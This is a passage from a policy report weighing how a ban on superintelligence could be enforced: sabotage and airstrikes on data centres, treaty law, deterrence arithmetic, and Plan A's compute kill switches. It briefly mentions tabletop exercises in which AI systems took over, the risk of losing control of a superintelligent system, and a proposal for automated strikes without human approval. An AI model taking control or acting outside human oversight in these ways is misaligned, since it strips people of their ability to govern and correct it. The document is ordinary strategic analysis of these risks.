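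The report includes bombing as an option. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls kinetic attacks the "final option" and the most dangerous one. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He is calling for planning, but planning also makes a later threat more credible.

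Much of the coverage missed these distinctions. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented an option as a proposal. Wilkins and TechRadar also wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he assumes its arrival for the sake of argument and does not judge whether or when it will come.

Stokes also doubts MAIM's assumption that AGI would make its owner dominant. CNAS argues that this would not happen automatically, because a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might fail. CNAS also says that China's AI researchers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is. If AGI brings only a modest advantage, a country that falls behind has much less reason to risk war over it.

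William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His criticism also applies to MAIM, whose attacks would be preventive and based on a forecast. However, Iran has already attacked data centres in an ordinary war, hitting Amazon's sites in the Gulf with missiles in March 2026 while it was fighting the United States.

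*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an angry opinion piece in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the idea could move from think tanks into official policy, and said China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. It also took Stokes's remark about working from the science to the "policy implications" as an admission that he wanted influence, though he had been describing how earlier officials learned about nuclear weapons.

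A Global Times opinion piece presented the report as the latest stage of an American effort to hold back Chinese technology, and did not discuss whether China's own AI projects could endanger others. The piece is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows how a threat that Hendrycks and Khoja would describe as self-defence can look in China.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar campaign in its Plan B, a US-led effort to slow China. In Delaney's example, China attacks because it is behind and afraid of being dominated. But if the United States were ahead when it began such a campaign, it would be using sabotage to protect its lead. Chinese leaders could reasonably see that as part of an American bid for dominance, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

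### Survival and the rules

A government that would attack to avoid being dominated might not attack to uphold an agreement. If Britain signed MIRI's draft and then trained a medical model with ten times the permitted computation, it would clearly be in breach, and under the draft the other members should assume that it was seeking superintelligence. But hardly anyone in Washington would fear British domination, so an American president would have no reason under MAIM to bomb a data centre in Britain.

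If a Chinese laboratory found a much better training method and built a decisive system with less computation than the agreement's limit, an American president might still want to destroy the laboratory. He would have the same motive without any agreement.

A state's response to an attack would also depend on whether the attackers were still developing superintelligence themselves. Under a treaty, the enforcers would have given it up and could invite inspectors to confirm this. MAIM allows a government to sabotage a rival while continuing its own work. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China did this, and that an offer to slow down together would make it more likely to back down.

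The two motives can still support each other. If China broke an agreement by starting a huge training run, the United States would have reason both to enforce the agreement and to protect itself. Inspections could provide evidence of the violation, and fear of Chinese dominance could make the American threat easier to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something similar when they say that basic forms of MAIM need no new treaty but more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

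But that fear would depend on what the president expected the run to produce. In the case that opened this report, the intelligence agencies disagreed about how capable the system would be. A president who believed the lower estimates would have no reason to fear domination, and his only reason to attack a nuclear power would be that it had broken the agreement.

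## The view that no state would risk war over a breach of a treaty

Sceptics think that a president with no better reason to attack a nuclear power than a broken treaty would let the breach pass. Their argument, the "mere treaty violation" problem, goes as follows:

1. The harm from a breach is theoretical and disputed. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about what one would do.
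2. The harm from war with a nuclear power is certain and near. Every leader knows what a nuclear warhead does to a city.
3. Breaches come in small steps. A government can exceed the limit by a tenth, then by half, then double it, and no single step looks worth a war.
4. Each ally would prefer another to strike, because retaliation would fall hardest on whoever sent the bombers.
5. Nobody therefore carries out the threat, and the violator, who can follow the same reasoning, starts the run.

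The argument applies even to leaders who signed the ban in good faith, though parts of it are exaggerated. An airstrike would almost certainly kill people, but nuclear war would only be possible, and leaders have sometimes accepted that risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba in 1962. The point about allies also depends on who the violator is. If China broke the ban, only the United States would have much chance of destroying a data centre deep inside the country without nuclear weapons, so it could hardly wait for another country to act. Its allies Japan and South Korea, though, host American airbases within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and either might refuse to let the bombers take off.

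### The sceptics on mutual sabotage

The sceptics have mostly written about MAIM, which has no treaty to enforce. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with the nuclear standoff it is modelled on. In that standoff, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. The victim can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them, and has weapons left that will almost certainly get through. Both sides understand this in advance. AI development has no trigger as clear, and China might not even see American progress if companies spread the work over many sites or put it underground.

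A defender of MAIM replied below the article that an intelligence recursion would be a clear enough red line and would happen slowly enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

A treaty would fix some of these defects. If it set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, everyone would know the limit, however arbitrary, and inspectors could report that a government had exceeded it. A ban might also weaken what Wildeford and Delaney call status quo bias. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. After a ban, the training would be illegitimate too, though the missiles would probably still shock people more.

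A treaty would do much less to reduce the risk of retaliation. The United States has warned of a nuclear response to a major cyberattack, so China could be risking nuclear war even if it sabotaged an American project without firing a shot. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer to take their chances with an American superintelligence. To attack, those leaders would have to be very confident that the danger was real, not just accept it in theory.

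In March 2025, the same month Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, RAND published a commentary criticizing it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restated the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argued that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. His third objection was that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to prevent the strike, which gives countries a reason to hurry.

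Rehman and colleagues worried most about what such threats would do before any attack. Each side would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate and neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, some state has to be ready to strike first, and the same is true of a ban that governments enforce by bombing.

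The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker if a ban works as MIRI intends. Once governments had moved their large stocks of chips into declared sites, a violator might be using only one or two of those sites. Gathering intelligence would still be a problem, because inspectors can count computing operations more easily than they can judge what a finished AI system will do.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, faster in some fields than in others, so that at no single moment could one country dominate the rest. This supports the sceptics' claim that no single breach would seem worth a war. It fits less well with the warning that a country could win the race and then block an attack, because that warning assumes a sudden and decisive advance. He concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden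 leap might attack anyway.

He would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and harden their own facilities so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. These measures might calm a race without a ban, but under a ban, hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities would protect the violator.

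James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that the danger of domination by the winner of an AI race is large enough to justify preemptive attacks. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that cities would remain vulnerable to nuclear weapons even after the arrival of AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence. Disarming a well-prepared nuclear power would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, since the other side could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon therefore thinks the winner could not safely invade a nuclear power.

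That is a strong answer to the fear behind MAIM, but it doesn't address MIRI's fear, because Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. He does warn against arguing from the premise that AGI could have any power physics allows, because it would follow that the only rational course is to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Yudkowsky comes close to accepting that conclusion.

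### What the law allows

A government could lawfully respond to a breach by ceasing to observe the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A large forbidden training run would surely qualify. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate it. If it has many, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. This is a strange remedy for a breach of a ban on superintelligence, since it frees the injured governments to build what they fear.

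Injured governments may also take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement with the violator. These acts would normally be illegal but are meant to make the violator comply again. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for countermeasures in 2001 that exclude the threat or use of force.

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes it. A state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's drafters rely on this right of self-defence, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

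Governments that claim a right to use force before they are attacked often appeal to a formula from the 1840s, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". States enforcing a ban would struggle to meet that standard if they had already spent six months on protests and sanctions. American and British officials have read it more loosely, and consider whether the state is likely to have another chance to act. Using force in the last weeks before a training run finished might pass their test if the danger were clear enough.

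The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that other states may consider it an act of war. A frightened public might agree, but nothing in the UN Charter treats even very dangerous research as an armed attack.

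MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the problem by having its members consent in advance. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. But lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts after the government withdraws it, as a violator facing missile strikes presumably would. Countries that never joined would not have consented.

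A president determined to strike could ignore the law, as others have, but the law would still affect how other governments responded. If they considered the strike illegal, some would deny his bombers airspace. The violator could also present its own missile strikes as self-defence, which would make it easier for its allies to help.

### When a strike would be worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how sure a president would have to be. It uses four quantities, and the values given here are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them:

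- *p* is the chance, in his judgement, that the run causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it.
- *e* is the share of that chance that a strike would remove.
- *r* is the loss from the catastrophe divided by the loss from the war that a strike might start.
- *q* is the chance that the strike starts the war.

Count the loss from the war as 1, so that the catastrophe costs *r*. A strike reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by *p* × *e* × *r* and adds an expected loss of *q* from war. It is worth the risk only if

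*p* × *e* × *r* > *q*, or equivalently *p* > *q* ÷ (*e* × *r*).

Suppose the strike has a 10 percent chance of starting the war and would remove half the danger. For the strike to be worth the risk, *p*, the chance of catastrophe, must exceed 20 percent if the catastrophe would be as bad as the war, but only 2 percent if it would be ten times as bad. Two presidents could both accept 10 percent, a common figure among worried experts, for a particular run and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks mainly of his own country's survival and the other counts all the people who would never be born.

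A very high value of *r* leads to alarming conclusions. If extinction were 1,000 times as bad as the war, the president should strike even if the chance of catastrophe were only one in 5,000. Few leaders would trust their estimates of such small risks, and rightly, because intelligence agencies cannot tell a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000.

The other two quantities matter just as much. An even chance that the violator has a second, hidden project that would succeed even if the first were destroyed halves *e* and doubles the required *p*. If Vice is right that war would follow an airstrike, *q* is 100 percent. The table gives the level that *p* must exceed in each case.

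| Chance that the strike starts the war (*q*) | Share of the danger removed (*e*) | Catastrophe as bad as the war (*r* = 1) | Catastrophe ten times as bad (*r* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | never worth it | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | never worth it | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | never worth it | 20% |
| 100% | 25% | never worth it | 40% |

If the war were likely to stay conventional, it would do less harm, and *r* would be higher. Someone could then agree with Vice that a war was certain and still favour the strike.

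Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that might lead a state to start a preventive war over AGI. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes their view that such attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that leaves it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to prevent this. Neither condition includes the breach of a treaty. The first roughly corresponds to a high *p* and *r*, and the second to a high *e* and a low *q*.

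Doubt about *p* can lead a president either to strike or to wait. Suppose half his advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and half at 1 percent, and he trusts both groups equally, so his own estimate is about 15 percent. If a strike carries a 10 percent risk of war and removes half the danger, that estimate is too low to justify one when *r* is 1, and he should wait for better intelligence. When *r* is 10, the estimate is more than high enough. He would still gain slightly by waiting to learn which advisers were right, but a 4 percent chance of the run finishing in the meantime would cancel that gain. Leaders who think extinction far worse than war would therefore tend to strike early and on poor evidence, which is the hair trigger that Rehman and colleagues feared.

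The same figures show why small breaches are hard to punish. Suppose each step past the limit adds one percentage point to *p*, and the president strikes only if *p* exceeds 2 percent. If he judges each step separately, he never strikes, even though the total passes his threshold at the third. He could avoid this mistake by adding up the steps, but he would then have to explain to voters and allies why the third small breach justified a war when the first two had brought only protests.

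Allies who cannot agree on which of them should strike also face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *p* is 5 percent, *r* is 10, and only the country that strikes runs the 10 percent risk of war. A single enforcer would find the strike worthwhile, but two equally capable enforcers would each have some reason to hold back in the hope that the other would act. The standard model gives a 16 percent chance that neither acts, and a 32 percent chance that no one acts if there are five enforcers. A treaty could reduce this risk by naming in advance who must strike, if the named country kept its word.

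A leader also has personal reasons to carry out a threat. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home when he makes a threat and backs down. He might risk a nuclear war to avoid losing an election, even though the war would be far worse, especially if he thought the chance of war was small. Letting a breach pass could also encourage others to violate the treaty, so a strike on one data centre might deter later breaches as well as remove the immediate danger.

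### How likely enforcement must be to deter

The violator also weighs its possible gain against its possible loss. Suppose it gains *G* if it finishes the run and loses *L* if an attack stops the run, both compared with never starting. If the chance of such an attack is *s*, the violator should hold back when *s* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If the violator would lose only the data centre in an attack, *L* might be a tenth of *G*. The threat then deters only if the violator puts the chance of a successful attack above 91 percent. That threshold falls to 50 percent if the loss would equal the gain, and to 10 percent if the loss would be nine times the gain. A threat to destroy buildings is therefore close to useless if the violator doubts it will be carried out, as Abecassis argued about MAIM. A threat of something much worse can work despite such doubts, but the worse the punishment,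 the less likely the enforcers are to inflict it on a country that can hit back.

These thresholds weaken the last step of the sceptics' argument, which assumes that the violator knows the threat is empty. The violator's leaders cannot know this, because they cannot see the president's private estimate of the danger, and the next president may have a different one. If they thought there was a one in four chance of a successful attack, they should still hold back whenever the harm from it would be more than three times the gain they hoped for.

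The enforcers also have options between bombing and giving in. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk that events will escalate out of control. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side usually won such contests. In an auction, the weaker side can win if it cares more. Enforcers who feared for their own survival might accept more risk than a government that only wanted a more powerful AI model. But once the enforcers had bombed its territory, that government would also be fighting to show that nobody could bomb it again, and it might then care as much as they did.

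A successful ban makes cheating more attractive in one respect. If every other country has stopped training large models, the one that continues gains a longer lead than it would in an open race, so *G* is larger.

Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. Suppose the violator's leaders think the run has a 5 percent chance of killing them, and that this would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Their expected gain falls by more than half. If an attack would be as bad for them as success would be good, the chance of attack needed to deter them drops from 50 percent to about 31 percent. At a 10 percent chance of death, they should not start the run even if nobody threatens them. Persuading a rival that superintelligence is dangerous might achieve more than adding bombers, and it carries no risk of war.

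### What a breach reveals about intent

Supporters of enforcement can reply that any breach is also evidence about the violator's motives. A government that secretly trains a forbidden model, knowing that others have threatened to bomb it, presumably wants the result very badly. The enforcers should therefore raise their estimate of *p* when they discover the training run, and a strike that was not worthwhile before might become so.

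Suppose a president thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is trying to build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that such an attempt would end in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 1 percent, below the 2 percent he needs to justify a strike even if the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the war. The rival then expels the inspectors and trains a model far above the limit. If a government seeking superintelligence is ten times as likely to do this as one that isn't, the chance that the rival is seeking it rises to about 34 percent and *p* to about 7 percent. A strike would then be worth the risk of war. If such a government is only twice as likely to do this, *p* stays just under 2 percent, and the sceptics are right that this breach would not justify risking war.

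The reply therefore works best when innocent governments would hardly ever behave as the violator did. The breach would have to be large, deliberate and concealed, and the accused would have to refuse an easy chance to clear its name. The reply works badly when a company has miscounted its operations, or when the limit is so low that people exceed it for ordinary reasons, such as training a medical model. MIRI's strict limit might catch a dangerous project earlier, but breaking it would reveal less about the violator's intentions. The draft requires members to assume the worst, but that assumption could be wrong.

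A well-chosen standard would make a threat easier to justify. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that threats to enforce well-defined safety standards differ from preemptive strikes. Such strikes become more likely, he says, partly because no such standards exist. He would reserve military threats for extreme cases in which a breach also creates a clear and imminent danger, for example by removing human oversight of risky AI research. Under that rule, exceeding a numerical limit would not by itself justify force.

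Even if the president becomes sure that the rival is trying to build superintelligence, he may still think that it would fail, or that the result would be harmless. And if the rival expected an attack and went ahead, it has probably prepared its retaliation, so the president should raise *q* along with *p*. If satellites showed new air defences around the data centre and missile launchers leaving their bases, he would have more reason both to believe that the run was dangerous and to fear what would happen if he bombed it.

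## The view that an agreement can be built so that nobody has to choose war

Some researchers accept that a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe, and look for agreements that depend on it less. They are working on the "rival AI deployment problem", the question of what a government should do when a rival is close to deploying AI that could give it dominance. The government can acquiesce, coerce the rival into stopping, or reach an agreement beforehand. The sceptics expect governments to acquiesce, and MIRI would have them coerce any country that broke an agreement. The proposals below are meant to make an agreement attractive enough, or breaking it pointless enough, that no government has to do either. One relies on each country's own reasons not to race, another gives each country control over its rival's chips, and a third is meant to convince rivals that they have nothing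 to fear.

### Why a country might not want to win the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want to build superintelligence before China does. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would still be a mistake.

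If an American superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the superintelligence was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid an attack if China failed to see what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, which is probably impossible for a project that large. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, in which case the United States could not count on winning.

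A project that survived all this would face two more dangers. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they point out that a decisive advantage requires extremely fast progress, and that control would be hardest during such progress. Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

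They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, although people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the difference, using made-up scores for one country's outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

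In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each country's best choice is to do what the other does. If each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has to be threatened into holding back. Katzke and Futerman therefore focus on verification, which gives countries that confidence.

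The worse a country would fare if it were left behind, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back. With the scores in the table, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If being left behind scored -10 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 92 percent sure. Governments that fear conquest would be close to the -10 case, so even in a trust dilemma, a modest doubt about the inspections could restart the race.

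The agreement still depends partly on fear of war, because the risk of attack is one reason why racing alone ranks below holding back together. If the sceptics are right that nobody would attack, that reason disappears. The dangers of losing control and of concentrated power would remain, but they alone would have to outweigh the benefits of dominance.

They might not do so for every leader. A president who believed that American companies had solved the control problem would have one less reason to hold back. He might also welcome the power that Katzke and Futerman fear, since he would hold it. The Chinese Communist Party does not govern a liberal democracy, so the risk of losing one would not deter it. If one government has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, it will race when it expects to get away with it. A rival that expects this will race too, even if its own preferences are those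 of a trust dilemma.

Inspections could still restrain such a government if the rival could catch up quickly. Cheating would then lead to a two-sided race, worth 2, instead of a lead worth 4, and the government might prefer the 3 it got from mutual restraint. This works only if a few weeks' head start doesn't decide the race, but Katzke and Futerman assume a very sudden advantage.

They are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to play no part in the wider economy, and they say verification has historically worked under those conditions. But the violator in the case that opened this report claims that its data centre serves hospitals and banks, and the same chips can be used for civilian services or for a superintelligence project.

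### Giving the rival a switch

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that the United States and China will distrust each other throughout. In its Plan A, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", the two governments strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and make AI research public. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres, and the governments could find many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach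 a decisive advantage.

Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets countries keep building chips, so that they can run many AI systems at or below the level of top human experts and grow rich from them. If the deal collapsed, everyone would be in more danger than if they had never signed it, because the extra chips would make an intelligence recursion much faster. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a recursion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

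Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, recommended combining two methods. New American chips could be built to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The United States could also put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, while China put its own in Canada. Each could then seize the other's chips without firing missiles at the other's territory. By contrast, he said, a Chinese missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war.

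The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as "a version of MAIM". But under MAIM a country only has to leave its data centres unfortified, while under Plan A it would give its rival the means to disable them.

Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the odds of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual authors' estimates of between 3 and 15 percent, and says the group's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even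 if Plan A goes ahead, but thinks every alternative is worse.

### How the deal would collapse

Kokotajlo sketched one way the deal might fail. After several good years, an American president enthusiastic about AI takes office. Researchers have made real progress in controlling AI, and some American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. The companies start an intelligence recursion in their data centres, which under Plan A would be in Mongolia.

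Other governments learn of it almost immediately, because the logs of research activity are public. China asks the American regulator to stop the work, and the regulator replies that it is safe. China threatens tariffs. The companies continue, and perhaps the United States also stops publishing the logs, so outsiders can't tell how far the work has gone.

China then stops sending its codes, and the newer American chips shut down. If the Americans have bypassed the switch, Chinese troops cross the border into Mongolia, and the American staff destroy the chips before the troops can take them. The United States retaliates by withholding its own codes and seizing China's data centres in Canada. Both countries are left with roughly the chips they had before the deal. They may well resume racing, but at about the old speed, so there is time to negotiate.

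Kokotajlo also described an ending in which the Chinese, Russian and European governments watch the Americans proceed and do nothing, because they think superintelligence will probably turn out fine and don't want to wreck their economies to stop it. The United States has called their bluff, and recursive self-improvement runs on many times more compute than it would have had without the deal.

### Whether China would use the switch

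Forethought considers this second ending the most worrying. Plan A needs China to be willing to destroy American data centres, but fear of losing its own would deter China, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

China would also be worse off in the race that followed. Forethought uses the plan's figures for 2040, when the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each country would also have older chips stored beyond its rival's reach, with the United States holding 80 percent of these and China 8 percent. By destroying the new chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly replace the lost chips. Forethought argues that by then, such factories and robots would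 make up most of the physical economy in both countries.

In the previous section, a president needed to think catastrophe more than 2 percent likely before risking a 10 percent chance of a war a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The switch replaces that possible war with a certain economic loss and leaves the other figures the same. If losing the compute is a twentieth as bad as the war, the required chance of catastrophe falls to 1 percent. If the economy has come to depend on AI so much that the loss is a fifth as bad as the war, it rises to 4 percent. These figures are illustrations, and they leave out the remaining risk that a seizure leads to war. But Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would start high and keep growing, so the threat would become less believable during the same years that a recursion became faster.

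Kokotajlo wants destroying compute to involve a heavy loss. If the loss were small, he says, governments would threaten it over tariffs. When the loss is heavy, a government will destroy compute only to stop something it fears even more, and will settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. In effect, he largely concedes the "mere treaty violation" problem. Under Plan A, nobody would destroy data centres just to punish a breach, and the threat could stop only activity that badly frightens a major power. If governments are wrong about what is dangerous, the switch won't help. Kokotajlo calls this the group's main concern, though he argues that several years of slower, public research would leave governments better informed.

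The group has tested Plan A in about ten tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. Kokotajlo says these went better on average than the group's other exercises. But in roughly two of them, a new administration lifted the restrictions and AI systems then took over. The exercises began with both governments already wanting a deal, so they provide little evidence about whether the governments could reach one.

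Forethought suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. The threat would then no longer depend on a leader's willingness to order the strike. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, and Trump and Xi have reportedly agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI.

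Forethought leans towards avoiding the problem by banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal broke down, a country that wanted to race would first have to spend years building hardware. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A, because governments can't make people forget an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Extra compute would also let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient.

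### The host countries and the first move

Canada and Mongolia might refuse to take part. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer, because host countries could ask for money, a share of the data centres and some influence over AI. Friedman objects that Plan A treats the hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries with their own interests.

Even if the host countries agreed, there would be difficulties. Mongolia lies between China and Russia, and either could put pressure on its government long before any breach. To seize Chinese data centres, the United States might have to send troops into Canada, a NATO ally. Canada could consent to this in the original deal and later change its mind, as could the members of MIRI's agreement. A host could even destroy the data centres itself, so a third government would have the power to shut them down.

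The arrangement gets harder with more than two AI powers. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres where the United States could destroy them and others where China could. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the European data centres within China's reach. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States could not stop them.

A country can also be tempted to use its switch first. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a country less dependent on AI could gain by destroying everyone's compute. Suppose China's economy is 80 percent of the size of America's, and that losing the data centres would cost the United States 40 percent of its economy and China 15 percent. China's economy would then be about an eighth larger than America's. But by Forethought's figures, China's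 share of the remaining compute would collapse, so China would have more reason to use the switch in a contest over trade or Taiwan than in a race to superintelligence. The plan intends the reverse.

Friedman adds that valuable, exposed assets create pressure to act before the other side does. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive an attack, so their owner can wait to find out what has happened. A country that expected to lose its data centres within hours might use its own switch at once, even on a false alarm. The forum critique notes that the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be a disagreement among experts, so false alarms are a real risk.

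The critique also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents take over and bargain and threaten until Xi agrees. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought its loose arrangement was better than none. That may be true once a deal exists, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how it could avoid losing a large part of its economy in a quarrel.

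Friedman's main objection is that even inspections and switches that worked perfectly would not give either government a reason to keep the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A attracts China by sharing American algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. A breach would then do less harm, and so would leaving it unpunished, but such small commitments would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

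### Taking away the reason to strike

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do if it developed powerful AI anyway. A rival might attack because it feared "trampling", their term for America using such AI to threaten the rival's survival. They propose, as one option to weigh against others, that the United States make believable commitments not to trample rivals. They argue that this would serve American interests because even a war that America won would be extremely damaging. They cite the Cold War as a precedent because the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

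Some commitments work because breaking them would harm whoever made them. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that his country's reputation would suffer if he broke his word. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Their "foreclosure guarantees" would go further and make it very difficult or impossible for a government to trample other countries' sovereignty, even if it wanted to.

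Promises are hard to trust here because the gains from dominating the world might be so large that no ordinary penalty would outweigh them. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it was strong enough. Even if China believed the current president, it might worry that his successor would have different intentions, or that overwhelming power would change the president himself. This is close to Friedman's objection to Plan A.

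Patell and Guest find that a believable promise is very hard to make if a rival is certain that the United States alone will gain such power. It might take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. The task is easier if the rival is unsure that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample its rivals. It is also easier if the rival expects to catch up later, because the promise then has to hold only for a while.

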